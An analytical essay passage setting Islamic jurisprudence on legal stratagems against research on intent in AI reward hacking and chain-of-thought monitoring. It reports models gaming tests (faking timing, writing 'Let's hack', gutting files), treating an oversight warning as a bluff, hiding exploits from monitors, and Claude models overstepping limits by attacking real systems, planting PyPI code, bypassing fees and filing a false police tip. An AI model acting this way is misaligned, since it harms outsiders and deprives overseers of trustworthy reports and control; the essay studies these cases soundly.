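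The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the released o3, across different wordings of the instruction. It seems to have been responding to what the hint meant, rather than just to the most conspicuous thing in the prompt. When the experimenters renamed the field that held the hint, the model followed it increasingly over training if the field was called "score" or "grade", but not if it was called "cost" or "loss". The model even worked out hints written in a notoriously unreadable programming language.

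The experimenters then tried to remove any doubt about what they wanted. They told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers want, and made their instructions increasingly emphatic. The late version still sometimes followed the hint, even when told that a human would review its reasoning if it disobeyed. It sometimes concluded that this threat was a bluff.

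That conclusion shows how hard it is to remove ambiguity by adding words. A model that thinks a warning is a bluff may also think an instruction is a trick and that the experimenters secretly want it to follow the hint. The experimenters warn against assuming the model believes whatever the prompt tells it. In the comments on their post, one reader argues that only a model close to seeking immediate reward would cheat so openly, since a model with hidden long-term plans would avoid giving itself away. Someone on the experimenters' side replies that nobody can tell which kind of model it is.

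This disagreement matters for predicting what the model will do next, but not for the juristic rule. A *tahlil* husband may marry out of friendship for the first husband or for a fee. Either way, he intends the woman to return to the first husband. Similarly, a model that pursues reward as a means to something else still intends to get the reward.

The toy environment grew out of earlier work on the same training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found that the model increasingly reasoned about how its tasks were graded and monitored. In one task, they told it that a high score would block its release, which gave it a reason to do badly. Its reasoning about being evaluated increased over training, but not when they reversed the rule so that a low score would block its release. The reasoning depended on the incentive, though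 this does not show what the model wanted from being released.

Højmark and colleagues avoided some of the trouble with prompts by training beliefs into the models instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, explains why the two copies of each model had to learn opposite beliefs. A model that learns that its grader likes a certain coding style might adopt the style because it infers that users like it too, or because it has read about it so often. If the model instead learns that the grader's preference conflicts with that of the user or OpenAI's leaders, it has to choose between them. The change over o3's training was mostly specific to the grader, since the model's preferences among the other authorities shifted much less.

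### Whether the models misunderstood

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, describes a task in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) in which o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program instead searched the scoring system for the correct answer, which had already been calculated, and returned that. It also disabled part of the timing, so that it appeared to run almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether the plan was in line with what the user intended, and o3 answered "no" every time.

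But on some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploit was what the user wanted. METR acknowledges that a model may treat such tasks as games in which unconventional solutions are welcome. In one set of runs, models wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest, although there were no answers to read. METR counted this as reward hacking but conceded that it was not clearly cheating.

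The ten answers are good evidence that o3 understood the user in that task. They are weaker evidence about what guided it as it worked, because a question can bring to mind something that played no part in the decision. For example, a driver may remember the speed limit when asked, even if he wasn't thinking about it when he passed the sign.

METR also tried clearer instructions on another task, running o3 20 times with each of four additions to the prompt. Telling the model to solve the task as intended, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned an exploit in most runs. It also planned one in 14 of the 20 runs where the prompt described the work as helping scientists whose research depended on it. METR thinks o3 probably recognised that this story was contrived. Human testers were paid for high scores, but METR knows of only one who used an exploit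 like those of the models. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

If the user forbade the exploit, a jurist would class the model's use of it as plain disobedience, not as a stratagem. But if forbidding the exploit hardly changes how often the model uses it, uncertainty about permission was probably not the main reason the model used it in the ambiguous cases.

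In other experiments, clear instructions reduced cheating more. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models on eight kinds of task. In one, the model had to write a program that passed a set of tests, but the tests included a mistake, so only a wrong program could pass them all. Allowing models to submit nothing if they noticed a problem, or explicitly forbidding the exploit, substantially reduced cheating but did not end it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and likewise found that instructions to obey the rules reduced cheating without eliminating it. Ambiguity therefore seems to explain some of the exploits, and how many depends on the model and the task.

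Two further results bear on whether models cheat by habit or by deliberation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues reasoned that if models cheated by instinct and generally behaved decently when they deliberated, giving them more time to reason should make them cheat less. Averaged over the tasks, all six models they tested cheated more at high reasoning effort than at low. The difference was small for some, and every model cheated less at high effort on at least one task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found that models with a memory of earlier games tended to cheat again once they had cheated. That looks like habit, although a person who discovers that cheating works may also repeat it deliberately.

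Incompetence is another possibility. A coding agent that deletes the wrong files may have forgotten its instructions. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), which collects reports of real incidents, has its classifier treat unclear cases as ordinary mistakes. It also points out that this assumption becomes less plausible as models get better at understanding complicated tasks. METR similarly contrasts the boat-racing system with o3, which can explain what its users want.

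### Whether "intends" is only a convenient description

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that the models intend anything. People say a chess program "wants" to protect its queen because this helps them predict its moves. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why this stance is unreliable for language models. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can infer from its behaviour whether it thinks there is unattended food nearby. We are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs. Several combinations of the two may predict the same actions, and there may be no fact about which combination is correct.

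Ward and colleagues acknowledge that the behavioural definition also applies very widely. A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is cold, but leaves it off if the room is guaranteed to be warm anyway, so by this definition it intends to warm the room. Describing a thermostat this way is harmless, but it is hardly what Ibn Taymiyya meant by intention.

Ward and colleagues reply that the description becomes more appropriate the better a system adapts to changes in its world. The thermostat adapts to very few. If someone puts a candle under it, the heating will stay off even as the room freezes, and the thermostat cannot move the candle or find another source of heat. The models in the tic-tac-toe study found several ways around the rules and shifted between honest and dishonest options as the incentives changed. This is still a difference of degree, and some models remain close to the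 thermostat. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to always mark difficult tests to be skipped, without ever reasoning about reward.

Their experiment also answers part of the objection about beliefs and goals. Because they instil the beliefs, they only have to infer the goals. They tested the method on three models that they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. The method could have given the wrong answer, so it does more than redescribe behaviour already seen.

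A model that cheats is not necessarily pursuing its grader's approval. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptic argues that Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, acts more as if it were obeying an overpowering urge than pursuing a goal such as satisfying the user. A reply points to the experiment with instilled beliefs, but that experiment did not include any Claude model, so it cannot settle what drives Opus. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of internal activity that found awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8, but a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

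Looking inside the models has not yet settled the matter either. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers should support claims about misaligned models, asks them to state whether their evidence concerns behaviour, function or internal causes, and to list innocent explanations such as role-play and confusion. *U-Space* (2026) used 100 pairs of answers to the same tasks, with one answer in each pair gaming the stated measure and the other doing the task properly. Its detector could distinguish the two kinds of answer from the internal activity of three models, even for methods of cheating that had not been used to build it. The paper concluded that the detector still did not reveal an intent to cheat.

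Ibn Taymiyya held the *tahlil* marriage void even when nobody could ever prove why the man had married, so his rule requires a fact about the aim, not just a convenient description. Whether a model would have left the tests alone if they had already passed is a fact about its weights, regardless of whether anyone runs the experiment or how they describe the model. In this respect it resembles the husband's unspoken reason for marrying. Whether it also amounts to a will is harder to say, because Ibn Taymiyya was thinking of people who answer to God for their choices, and no experiment on a model's behaviour can show that the model is one of them.

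## Whether a chain of thought that plans an exploit proves intent

A letter in which the husband explained his plan before the wedding would be useful evidence to a judge who suspected a *tahlil* marriage. Reasoning models sometimes produce something similar when they write a plan to cheat in their chain of thought. If developers could take such plans at face value, they would have much less need to test a model's aims by guaranteeing outcomes or changing incentives.

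### Plans written before the exploit

OpenAI found many such plans while training what was then its most advanced reasoning model. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, describes how the model had to add features to existing software so that all the tests passed. In one run it wrote that a complete solution would be hard, that ending the program early would let the tests finish cleanly, and that this was "unnatural but tests might pass". In another, after repeatedly failing to solve the problem properly, it wrote "Let's hack" and made the program return whatever error codes the tests expected. When pandas, a widely used data library, produced an error, the model wrote a fake version of the parts it needed. It also deleted or hollowed out 19 other files until every test passed.

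The researchers had GPT-4o, a weaker model, read the record of each attempt and look for cheating. One version of this monitor saw only the model's actions and final output, while the other also saw its reasoning. Two exploits had spread to nearly every coding task in the training run. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other raised a signal that makes testing software skip a test. A simple text search could find both exploits afterwards, so the researchers knew how many instances each version of the monitor had missed.

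| Exploit | Caught from actions alone | Caught from actions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the program early | 40% | 93% |
| Skipping the tests | 80% | 97% |
| Both exploits combined | 60% | 95% |

The better version of the monitor caught 95% of these exploits, but it saw the actions as well as the reasoning, and some of the reasoning may have helped only by explaining what obscure code was for. We therefore can't conclude that 95% of the exploits came with a written plan. In a further experiment on a less advanced model, the monitor read only the reasoning. The researchers told this model not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed all the tests but failed at least one after they undid its changes to them. By halfway through the model's training, the monitor caught almost every cheating attempt, so the model nearly always wrote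 something that revealed the exploit.

Baker and colleagues show two exploits that the monitor let through even though it had identified the suspicious code. It passed one because the model had also written some working functionality, and the other because it classed the skipped tests as covering optional features. The word "hack" is also ambiguous, since programmers sometimes use it for a crude but honest fix. The next step in the "Let's hack" run removes the doubt, because the model copied the expected error codes and left the feature unwritten.

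### Exploits that models do not mention

Researchers trained other models in environments with built-in exploits. The models learned to use the exploits, but in most cases they almost never mentioned them in their chains of thought. A model could also write a false account of how it had reached the rewarded answer. Training that rewarded only the outcome made chains of thought somewhat more faithful, but the improvement soon levelled off.

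The two sets of findings look contradictory, most likely because the exploits differed in difficulty. A model can hardly write a fake data library without working out what the library has to do, but it can use a leaked answer in a single step. Baker and colleagues similarly report that their own monitoring was good at catching elaborate exploits but worse at catching simple ones, such as special formatting or a phrase that fools an automatic grader.

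METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) reports experiments suggesting that chains of thought may contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice, even though they do not record everything that affects a decision. It recommends treating the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model remember and plan, rather than as a narrative of its thinking. Similarly, a person might write down subtotals when adding twenty prices but would not need to when adding seven and five. On this view, we can infer little from the absence of a written plan when an exploit is simple, but rather more when it is complicated.

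Researchers also disagree about whether an omission makes a chain of thought unfaithful. They often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question, and count the reasoning as unfaithful if the hint changes the model's answer but the model does not mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that this test assumes a model's internal computation can be neatly translated into a step-by-step account. The objection is fair, since any account of reasoning leaves something out, but an omission can matter a great deal when the question is about intent. For example, a husband might describe his courtship, the dower and the wedding accurately but omit the payment from the first husband that would suggest why he married.

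A monitor that finds no plan may also have failed to recognise one. Baker and colleagues imagine a model that judges Sally the better candidate for a job but recommends Tim because it does not want to hire women. The model might state this motive openly in its reasoning, but in French, when the monitor can read only English. The monitor would struggle to distinguish this from reasoning that omits the motive. Developers can also destroy this evidence by penalising a model for writing down its plans, which can remove the plans from its reasoning without stopping the exploits.

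### How much a plan or a silence proves

Suppose a developer has records of 10,000 runs, and 1,000 of them contain an exploit. Before the developer reads any reasoning, a given run has a 10% chance of containing one. Suppose also that the model writes down a plan to cheat in only 2% of the runs in which it cheats. In 0.1% of the honest runs, it writes down such a plan but does not carry it out.

Then 20 exploiting runs and 9 honest runs contain a plan. If the developer finds a plan, the chance of an exploit rises from 10% to 20/29, or 69%. The other 980 exploiting runs are silent, as are 8,991 honest ones, so if the developer finds no plan, the chance is 980/9,971, or 9.8%. In terms of odds, the calculation for a silent run is:

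odds after reading = odds before × (0.98 / 0.999)

The fraction is so close to 1 that the absence of a plan from the chain of thought is almost no evidence against intent. It is useful evidence only if the model usually writes its plans down.

| Exploiting runs with a written plan | Chance of an exploit if there is a plan | Chance of an exploit if there is no plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 69% | 9.8% |
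| 50% | 98% | 5.3% |
| 95% | 99% | 0.6% |

A developer therefore cannot be reassured by a chain of thought that doesn't mention an exploit without knowing how often the model writes about its exploits on that kind of task. The less advanced model in OpenAI's experiment was near the bottom row late in its training, while the models that almost never mentioned their exploits were near the top row.

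How strongly a plan indicates an exploit depends heavily on how often plans also appear in honest runs. If 1% of honest runs contained a plan instead of 0.1%, 90 honest runs would have one, against the same 20 exploiting runs, and finding a plan would raise the chance of an exploit only to 18%. This could easily happen if the monitor flagged every run in which the model considered an exploit and rejected it.

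Often the developer can already see the exploit in the code and wants to know whether the model was trying to make the tests pass. Suppose it was in half of its exploits, and in the other half it altered the tests out of habit. Suppose too that it wrote a plan in 4% of the deliberate exploits and in none of the habitual ones. Out of 100 exploits, 2 would come with a plan, and both would be deliberate. Of the 98 without a plan, 48 would be deliberate, so the absence of a plan lowers the probability that an exploit was deliberate only from 50% to 49%, which is very weak evidence of habit.

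That calculation assumes that a model acting from habit never writes a plan. If it sometimes does, because writing plans is also a habit, then a plan is weaker evidence of an aim.

### Wanting the tests to pass

An experiment with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, shows how much suspicious-looking reasoning can accompany honest work. Researchers gave the model coding problems that included an incorrect test, and encouraged it in the prompt to game the tests. The model attempted each problem ten times, and the researchers kept only solutions that did not cheat. They then trained it on 146 of these solutions and the reasoning behind them, using prompts without that encouragement. The model cheated more afterwards, although every training example was honest.

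Half of the reasoning texts in the training examples mentioned a test case, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that one of the tests was wrong. Of ten texts that one of the researchers picked at random, two looked clearly suspicious, one was borderline and seven looked innocent.

The developers also want the tests to pass, so a monitor that treated this intention as an admission of cheating would have flagged nearly a third of these honest solutions. "I need to make this test pass" is compatible with both honesty and cheating, much as "I want to marry her" is compatible with both an ordinary marriage and *tahlil*. An admission would have to include a plan to defeat the tests, such as making the program recognise the test inputs.

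The reasoning still seems to have had some effect. A plausible explanation, in line with Turner's account of reward, is that training reinforced the model's attention to the tests along with the honest answers, and that this attention later led it to cheat. The researchers could have tested this more directly by training a model on the answers alone, or on the same answers with reworded reasoning, but they did neither.

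The same examples made GPT-4o cheat more but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheat less. Every model still ended up cheating more than it did when trained with the prompt left in.

### Whether the plan is an admission

The jurists counted an admission if the speaker understood the words, meant them and was not merely reciting them. OpenAI's examples are good evidence of understanding. In one run, the model wrote that the tests checked only a certain function and that it could "fudge" this, then made the function always return "true". To do that, it had to connect the words with the right piece of code and with what the tests would do. The Persian speaker who repeats an Arabic divorce formula without understanding it could not use the words to plan anything.

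Recitation is harder to rule out. Language models learn from human writing, which includes programmers complaining about tests and joking about skipping them. Baker and colleagues point out that once a model has written that a task looks hard and that it will try skipping some tests, skipping them becomes a more natural continuation than actually fixing the code. The plan might therefore begin as a stock phrase from the training data, and the model might then carry out the exploit because it fits the phrase.

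If a chain of thought that plans an exploit were recitation, it would be a strange sort, because it would cause the exploit. A clerk who reads a debtor's letter aloud admits nothing, but if he read "I owe Zayd a hundred dirhams" and then paid the money, we would start to wonder whose debt it was. Similarly, the fact that a model's words come from other people's writing doesn't show that the model isn't using them, since people also learn their words from others.

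But a phrase can also trigger an act without serving as a plan. A soldier who has drilled for years may drop to the ground at a shouted order before he has thought about what it means. To distinguish a plan from such a trigger, researchers need to check whether the act depends on what the words mean. They can also apply Ward and colleagues' test to the plan itself, and see whether the model abandons the plan when the tests already pass.

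An admission can be evidence of intent even if it did not cause the act. A husband who tells his friends a month after the wedding that it was a *tahlil* marriage gives good evidence of his aim, though he spoke too late to affect it. Similarly, Baker and colleagues argue that a model's chain of thought could explain its action without causing it, since the same internal computation could produce both. They consider such an explanation enough for monitoring.

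They are right about monitoring, but intent is harder to prove. The husband knows why he married and has something to lose by admitting it. It is unclear whether a model reliably knows why it acts, or has anything to lose by confessing. If its words do not guide its actions, the main reason left to believe them is that exploits have usually followed such plans. That is a good reason to expect an exploit, but a weaker reason to accept the model's account of why it cheated, because a text can predict an act correctly and still give the wrong motive.

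A plan written before the act is at least better evidence of intent than an answer to a later question, since a model trained to be agreeable may confess because it is accused. Researchers who question a model after the event often put the accusation to it, whereas in the story of Ma'iz, the Prophet kept offering him ways to withdraw his confession.

### Changing the words and watching the act

In the running example, a model writes that it will alter the tests and then does so. A researcher can stop the run after the model writes the plan but before it acts, change the text of the plan, and restart the run from that point many times.

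| Change to the reasoning | Result if the plan guides the act | Result if the plan only accompanies it |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the plan with one to repair the program | The model alters the tests less often | It alters them about as often |
| Change which test file the plan names | The model alters the newly named file | It alters the original file |
| Add an irrelevant sentence | Little change | Little change |

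The irrelevant sentence controls for the possibility that any interruption might disturb the model. Changing the file name is perhaps the most informative edit, because text that merely triggered the exploit would not be expected to redirect the model to a different file.

A positive result would show that the text contributes to the act, but not that it contains all of the model's reasoning. Baker and colleagues give the example of a model that does half of its reasoning in the text and half in its internal activity. Editing the text would change what the model does, but the researcher still would not know how much of the reasoning was missing from the text.

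In September 2026, Anthropic reported experiments of this kind on incidents in which its Claude models had attacked real computer systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. The incidents raise the same question about evidence as reward hacking does, because the models gave written reasons for what they did. They are not a standard case of reward hacking, though, because the exercises did ask for a break-in.

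One of them was an internal research model whose assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise. It searched for the target, concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet, and attacked outsiders' systems. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. But when the researchers restarted it from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. They then wrote the first sentence of its reasoning themselves. The model backed off every time when they wrote that the environment was real, never when they wrote that it was simulated, and 14% of the time when they wrote a neutral sentence.

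The results for the two opposed sentences are strong evidence that the belief this model wrote down guided its action. They also show that researchers can establish this by experiment without first deciding whether the model has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Claude Mythos 5, another model involved in the incidents, planned to plant malicious code in PyPI, the public repository from which programmers install most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed the code. Throughout the run, it wrote that its surroundings were simulated. The researchers added signs that it was dealing with real systems just before it committed to the plan. This raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still went outside the exercise in about 45% of runs with or without the added signs.

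Here the stated belief changed but the action did not, so the model was probably not acting on that belief. This experiment differs from the other one because the researchers altered the evidence rather than the reasoning itself. However, Mythos 5 did always abandon its original route when the output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

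Mythos 5 could also recognise evidence that the systems were real. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the outputs from the incident one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgment for about 1% of them. In July, Anthropic had concluded, largely from what the models wrote, that they attacked real targets because they thought the targets were part of a simulation. In September, it regretted making such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's own statements.

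Momentum may be part of the explanation. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since. Its recent actions seem to have influenced it more than the instruction did, and perhaps more than the reasons it wrote down.

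A jurist would also have noticed that "this is a simulation" is an excuse, whereas "Let's hack" is closer to a confession. A husband who claims he married for love is speaking in his own favour, so his claim needs more support than an admission of *tahlil* would. Automatic monitors can miss this difference. Anthropic found that new monitors that read the chain of thought would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's reasoning that nobody was being harmed.

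We should be careful about applying the distinction to models, because it assumes that the speaker wants to be excused. There is a little evidence of something similar in models. When researchers stopped Mythos 5 and asked whether it might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of its answers. This rose to 27% when they described the answer as a private note that its operators would not read. When it admitted some chance of harm and they asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or narrowed its actions only 7% of the time. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

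### Reading the internal activity

Researchers can also compare what a model writes with its internal activity. Anthropic did this with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates the activity into ordinary sentences. In 234 of its actions, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated. For 44 of these (19%), the translation contained a signal that the environment was real, though nothing in the surrounding text did. At one point the model wrote that it was at a simulated payment page, while the translation described a real one.

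This looks like a man whose private thoughts contradict his public statement, but Anthropic acknowledges that the tool can produce false output. It considers the results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements did not reflect its internal state.

Signs of rationalisation are even harder to interpret. The researchers examined 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 described its actions as harmless and its surroundings as simulated. In 103 of them, about 4%, the tool repeatedly produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing". The model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated, so the tool may have been describing that argument rather than a hidden motive.

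To prove intent in the coding case, researchers would want to find internal activity that represents passing the tests as something to achieve by altering them, change that activity, and see whether the exploit disappears. A translation that mentions passing the tests would not be enough, since an honest programmer thinks about that too. Bush and colleagues did a comparable experiment when they steered their Sokoban agent by changing the plan inside its network. But a plan to push a box to the left is much simpler than a plan to cheat, and it is easier to check because researchers can compare it with the board.

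### Claude on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described milder cases in which Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. The models had also used link-shortening services to get around limits in their web-fetching tool. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

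Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and it came to a page about an unsolved murder with a Philadelphia police form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the site had given no description. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police found the tip in their records, marked as spam, only after Anthropic told them about it.

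A person who submitted this tip would have lied to the police, but the false words alone don't prove that the model intended to deceive. They are part of the act and don't explain why the model performed it. Haiku 4.5 may have written a typical tip because it had found a tip form and its job was to perform example tasks. In that case it was more like the teacher who recites the marriage formula to a class, except that it recited to a real police department. Researchers could test for an intention to deceive by telling the model either that detectives would read the tip or that the form was only for practice. If it submitted the same words in both cases, it would probably be filling in forms without regard to who would believe them, which would be reckless but would not show an aim to mislead anyone.

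The tip is also a poor example of a legal stratagem. Nothing blocked the result the model was pursuing, except arguably the ban on destructive submissions, and there is no sign that the model chose the tip's form to avoid that ban.

The restricted-data case is a better candidate. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Claude queried a state agency's database without paying the fee the agency required. Anthropic classes most of the cases as "persistence", where Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop. If Claude works around a restriction only after the permitted route has failed, the workaround is probably a means of completing the task and not a habit.

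To confirm this, we would need to know how often Claude met similar restrictions and stopped. Rijo points out that the report does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs in which they occurred. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) does give a rate for a different test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 acted beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. If the same plan appeared just as often in the other 34 runs, it would be poor evidence of what led the model to exceed the scope in the nine.

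A chain of thought written before the query would be the most useful evidence about the unpaid fee. If Claude had written only that it needed the data, that would prove no more than a programmer's wish to see the tests pass would. A plan to avoid the charge, written after noting that the agency charged for access, would be much stronger evidence. If Claude then used the ordinary route whenever researchers gave it paid access, and dropped the workaround when they replaced the plan in its chain of thought, the evidence of an evasive aim would be about as good as a husband's letter from the night before his wedding.

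## Voiding an exploit without proving intent, and what that leaves out

Developers will seldom have evidence that good. Islamic law can sometimes do without it by blocking the means (*sadd al-dhara'i*), a rule that depends on what an act tends to cause, not on what the actor wants. The Qur'an, for example, tells Muslims not to insult idols, in case the people who worship them insult God in return. A Muslim who mocks an idol does not want anyone to insult God, but the rule forbids the mockery because it tends to have that result.

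### Risky means and deliberate evasion

Ibn Taymiyya draws on this rule in his treatise against the *tahlil* marriage. He argues that if the lawgiver forbids some acts only because they might lead to something forbidden, then an act done to reach the forbidden result deserves prohibition even more.

He also distinguishes risky means from stratagems, though an act can be both. Insulting idols is a risky means, but nobody does it as a stratagem. Selling sheep is ordinarily harmless, but it is a stratagem when an owner sells a few just before his alms tax falls due so that his flock drops below the taxable minimum. Combining a loan with a sale is both a risky means and a common stratagem, as when a merchant lends 1,000 dirhams and sells the borrower a handkerchief for 205.

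Ibn Taymiyya says in one of his fatwas that someone who aims at the forbidden result may not use the means at all, while someone who does not aim at it may use the means only when he needs to. For instance, a man may look at a woman he hopes to marry, although the law otherwise discourages such looks because of what they can lead to. Intent therefore still matters under this rule, because need does not excuse someone who is trying to evade the law.

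Ibn al-Qayyim thought that permitting stratagems would defeat the whole policy. He wrote that a king who forbade his soldiers something but left every route to it open would contradict himself and get the opposite of what he wanted.

### Credit sales in Maliki law

The Malikis blocked the means more often than any other school. Al-Qarafi, himself a Maliki, denied that the principle was theirs alone. He pointed out that all jurists forbid digging a well in a public road, and none forbids growing grapes for fear that someone will make wine. They disagree about cases in between, such as certain credit sales. Nu'man Jughaym, a modern scholar, replies that scriptural texts already settle the cases on which everyone agrees, so those cases do not show that the other schools accept the principle.

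The disputed sales are variations on the sale and buy-back. Suppose a merchant sells cloth for 120 dirhams due in a year and then buys it back. Maliki jurists look only at the money, since the merchant has the cloth again.

| When the merchant pays for the repurchase | At 100 dirhams | At 120 dirhams | At 140 dirhams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | Void | Valid | Valid |
| After 6 months | Void | Valid | Valid |
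| After 12 months | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| After 18 months | Valid | Valid | Void |

The repurchase is void whenever one party pays the other a smaller sum and later gets back a larger one, because that is the pattern of a loan at interest. If the merchant pays 140 after 18 months, the customer is the lender, since he paid 120 six months earlier.

A judge needs only the prices and the dates to apply this rule. The tailor who bought his cloth on credit to make coats never wanted a loan, but if his orders are cancelled and he sells the cloth back for 100 in cash, the judge will undo that sale too. On the usual Maliki view the original sale stands, so he keeps the cloth and still owes 120. The rule is this strict because Maliki law, according to Khalil's fourteenth-century manual, forbids on suspicion the arrangements that people often use for an unlawful purpose. It tolerates those that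 they seldom use that way.

Another Maliki, al-Qurtubi, graded means by how often they lead to the forbidden result. If an act usually leads to that result, a jurist must take account of it. If it does so half the time or seldom, Malikis disagree, and some dismiss the worry as a remote suspicion. He also observed that most scholars outside the school rejected the principle in theory but relied on it in many of their detailed rulings.

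A developer who voids every pass in which a model changed a test file is following the Maliki approach. Suppose the model changes a test file in 100 passing attempts, of which 90 are exploits and 10 are legitimate corrections of misprints. The rule discards 10 good repairs to get rid of 90 worthless passes, which is probably worthwhile. If exploits later fall to 5 for every 10 legitimate corrections, the rule discards two good repairs for each exploit. The developer might then do better to review each change individually.

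### An exploit with no aim behind it

The fourteenth-century Maliki jurist al-Shatibi asked in *al-Muwafaqat* what follows when an act and the intention behind it do not match. An act can comply with the law or violate it, and the person can intend either.

| | He intends to comply | He intends to violate |
|---|---|---|
| The act complies | He prays because it is his duty | He prays only to impress people, or drinks syrup thinking it is wine |
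| The act violates | He drinks wine thinking it is syrup | He drinks wine knowingly |

Al-Shatibi classed stratagems with prayer performed for show, because in both the act looks right but the intention is wrong. A model that alters tests to pass them, when nobody has told it to leave them alone, belongs in the same class. A model that changes a correct test because it thinks the test has a misprint is more like a man who drinks wine thinking it is syrup.

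An exploit that comes purely from habit fits none of these combinations, because each includes an intention. Al-Shatibi held that duties attach to acts through the intention behind them, so what a sleeper or a madman does is neither obedience nor disobedience. By the same reasoning, an exploit from habit would not be a sin, even if a model could sin.

An exploit can be void without proof of intent. Jurists distinguish rulings that tell people what they must or must not do from rulings that lay down causes, conditions and legal effects. These effects don't always depend on a person's act, as when sunset ends the day's fast. Validity belongs to the second kind of ruling, so a small child's sale can be void even if the child did nothing wrong. Compensation works in a similar way. If the child breaks a neighbour's jar, the neighbour can claim its price from the child's property, whether or not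 the child meant to break it.

The developer can therefore void a habitual exploit, but for a different reason from Ibn Taymiyya's. Passing the altered tests is not evidence of a repair, because they no longer check the program. This is true whether a scheming model altered them, a model did so out of habit, or a colleague overwrote the file by accident.

### Who answers for the model

A model owns no property, so a person or a company has to pay for the damage it does. Islamic law has a precedent in its rules on livestock. A camel belonging to the Companion al-Bara' ibn 'Azib got into a garden and damaged it. According to the hadith, the Prophet ruled that owners of gardens must guard them by day, but that owners of animals must pay for what the animals damage at night. The ruling did not depend on the camel's intentions. Most schools followed it, although the Hanafis did not.

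A party can also answer for another's actions through agency. Ibn Qudama held that if a merchant is forbidden to buy his cloth back at the lower price, his agent is forbidden to buy it for him, because the agent stands in the merchant's place. The agent might think he is making an ordinary purchase. The merchant's father, however, is allowed to buy the cloth for himself, because he is then a separate buyer.

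This matters for the requirement that the same party have the aim and choose the act. Suppose a company wants a high test score for its advertising and deliberately leaves the tests open to alteration. Its model alters them out of habit. The model has no evasive aim, but the company does and uses the model to carry it out. The case for treating the two as one party is then fairly strong, and the company is evading the customers who rely on the score.

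Most developers want working programs. A developer who knowingly trains on a flawed reward foresees exploits without aiming at them, so Ibn Taymiyya's rule against stratagems does not cover this case, though other rules might. Ibn Qudama considered a sale void if the seller knows, from the buyer's words or from circumstantial signs, that the buyer will use the goods for something forbidden. His examples include selling weapons to bandits, and the rule applies even if the seller does not want any robberies.

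A man who digs a well in a public road is a closer comparison than the bandit, who has a plan when the model may not. The man wants water and nobody plans the accident, but he has to pay if someone falls in. Under the general rule in the Majalla, the Ottoman civil code of the 1870s, someone who does damage directly is liable even if he did not mean to, while someone who causes it indirectly is liable only if he acted wrongfully. Digging on one's own land is not wrongful. By analogy, a developer who trains on a flawed reward in a sealed test environment has wronged no one, but one who then sells the model without mentioning the flaw has acted wrongfully and would be liable if it caused harm.

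The American law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach a similar position in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They worry that if liability depends on intention, companies could escape it by having AI do what their employees are not allowed to do. They would instead judge AI by objective standards, either asking whether its conduct was reasonable or ascribing to it the intention that such conduct would normally show. The people and companies that design, deploy and use the system would be responsible.

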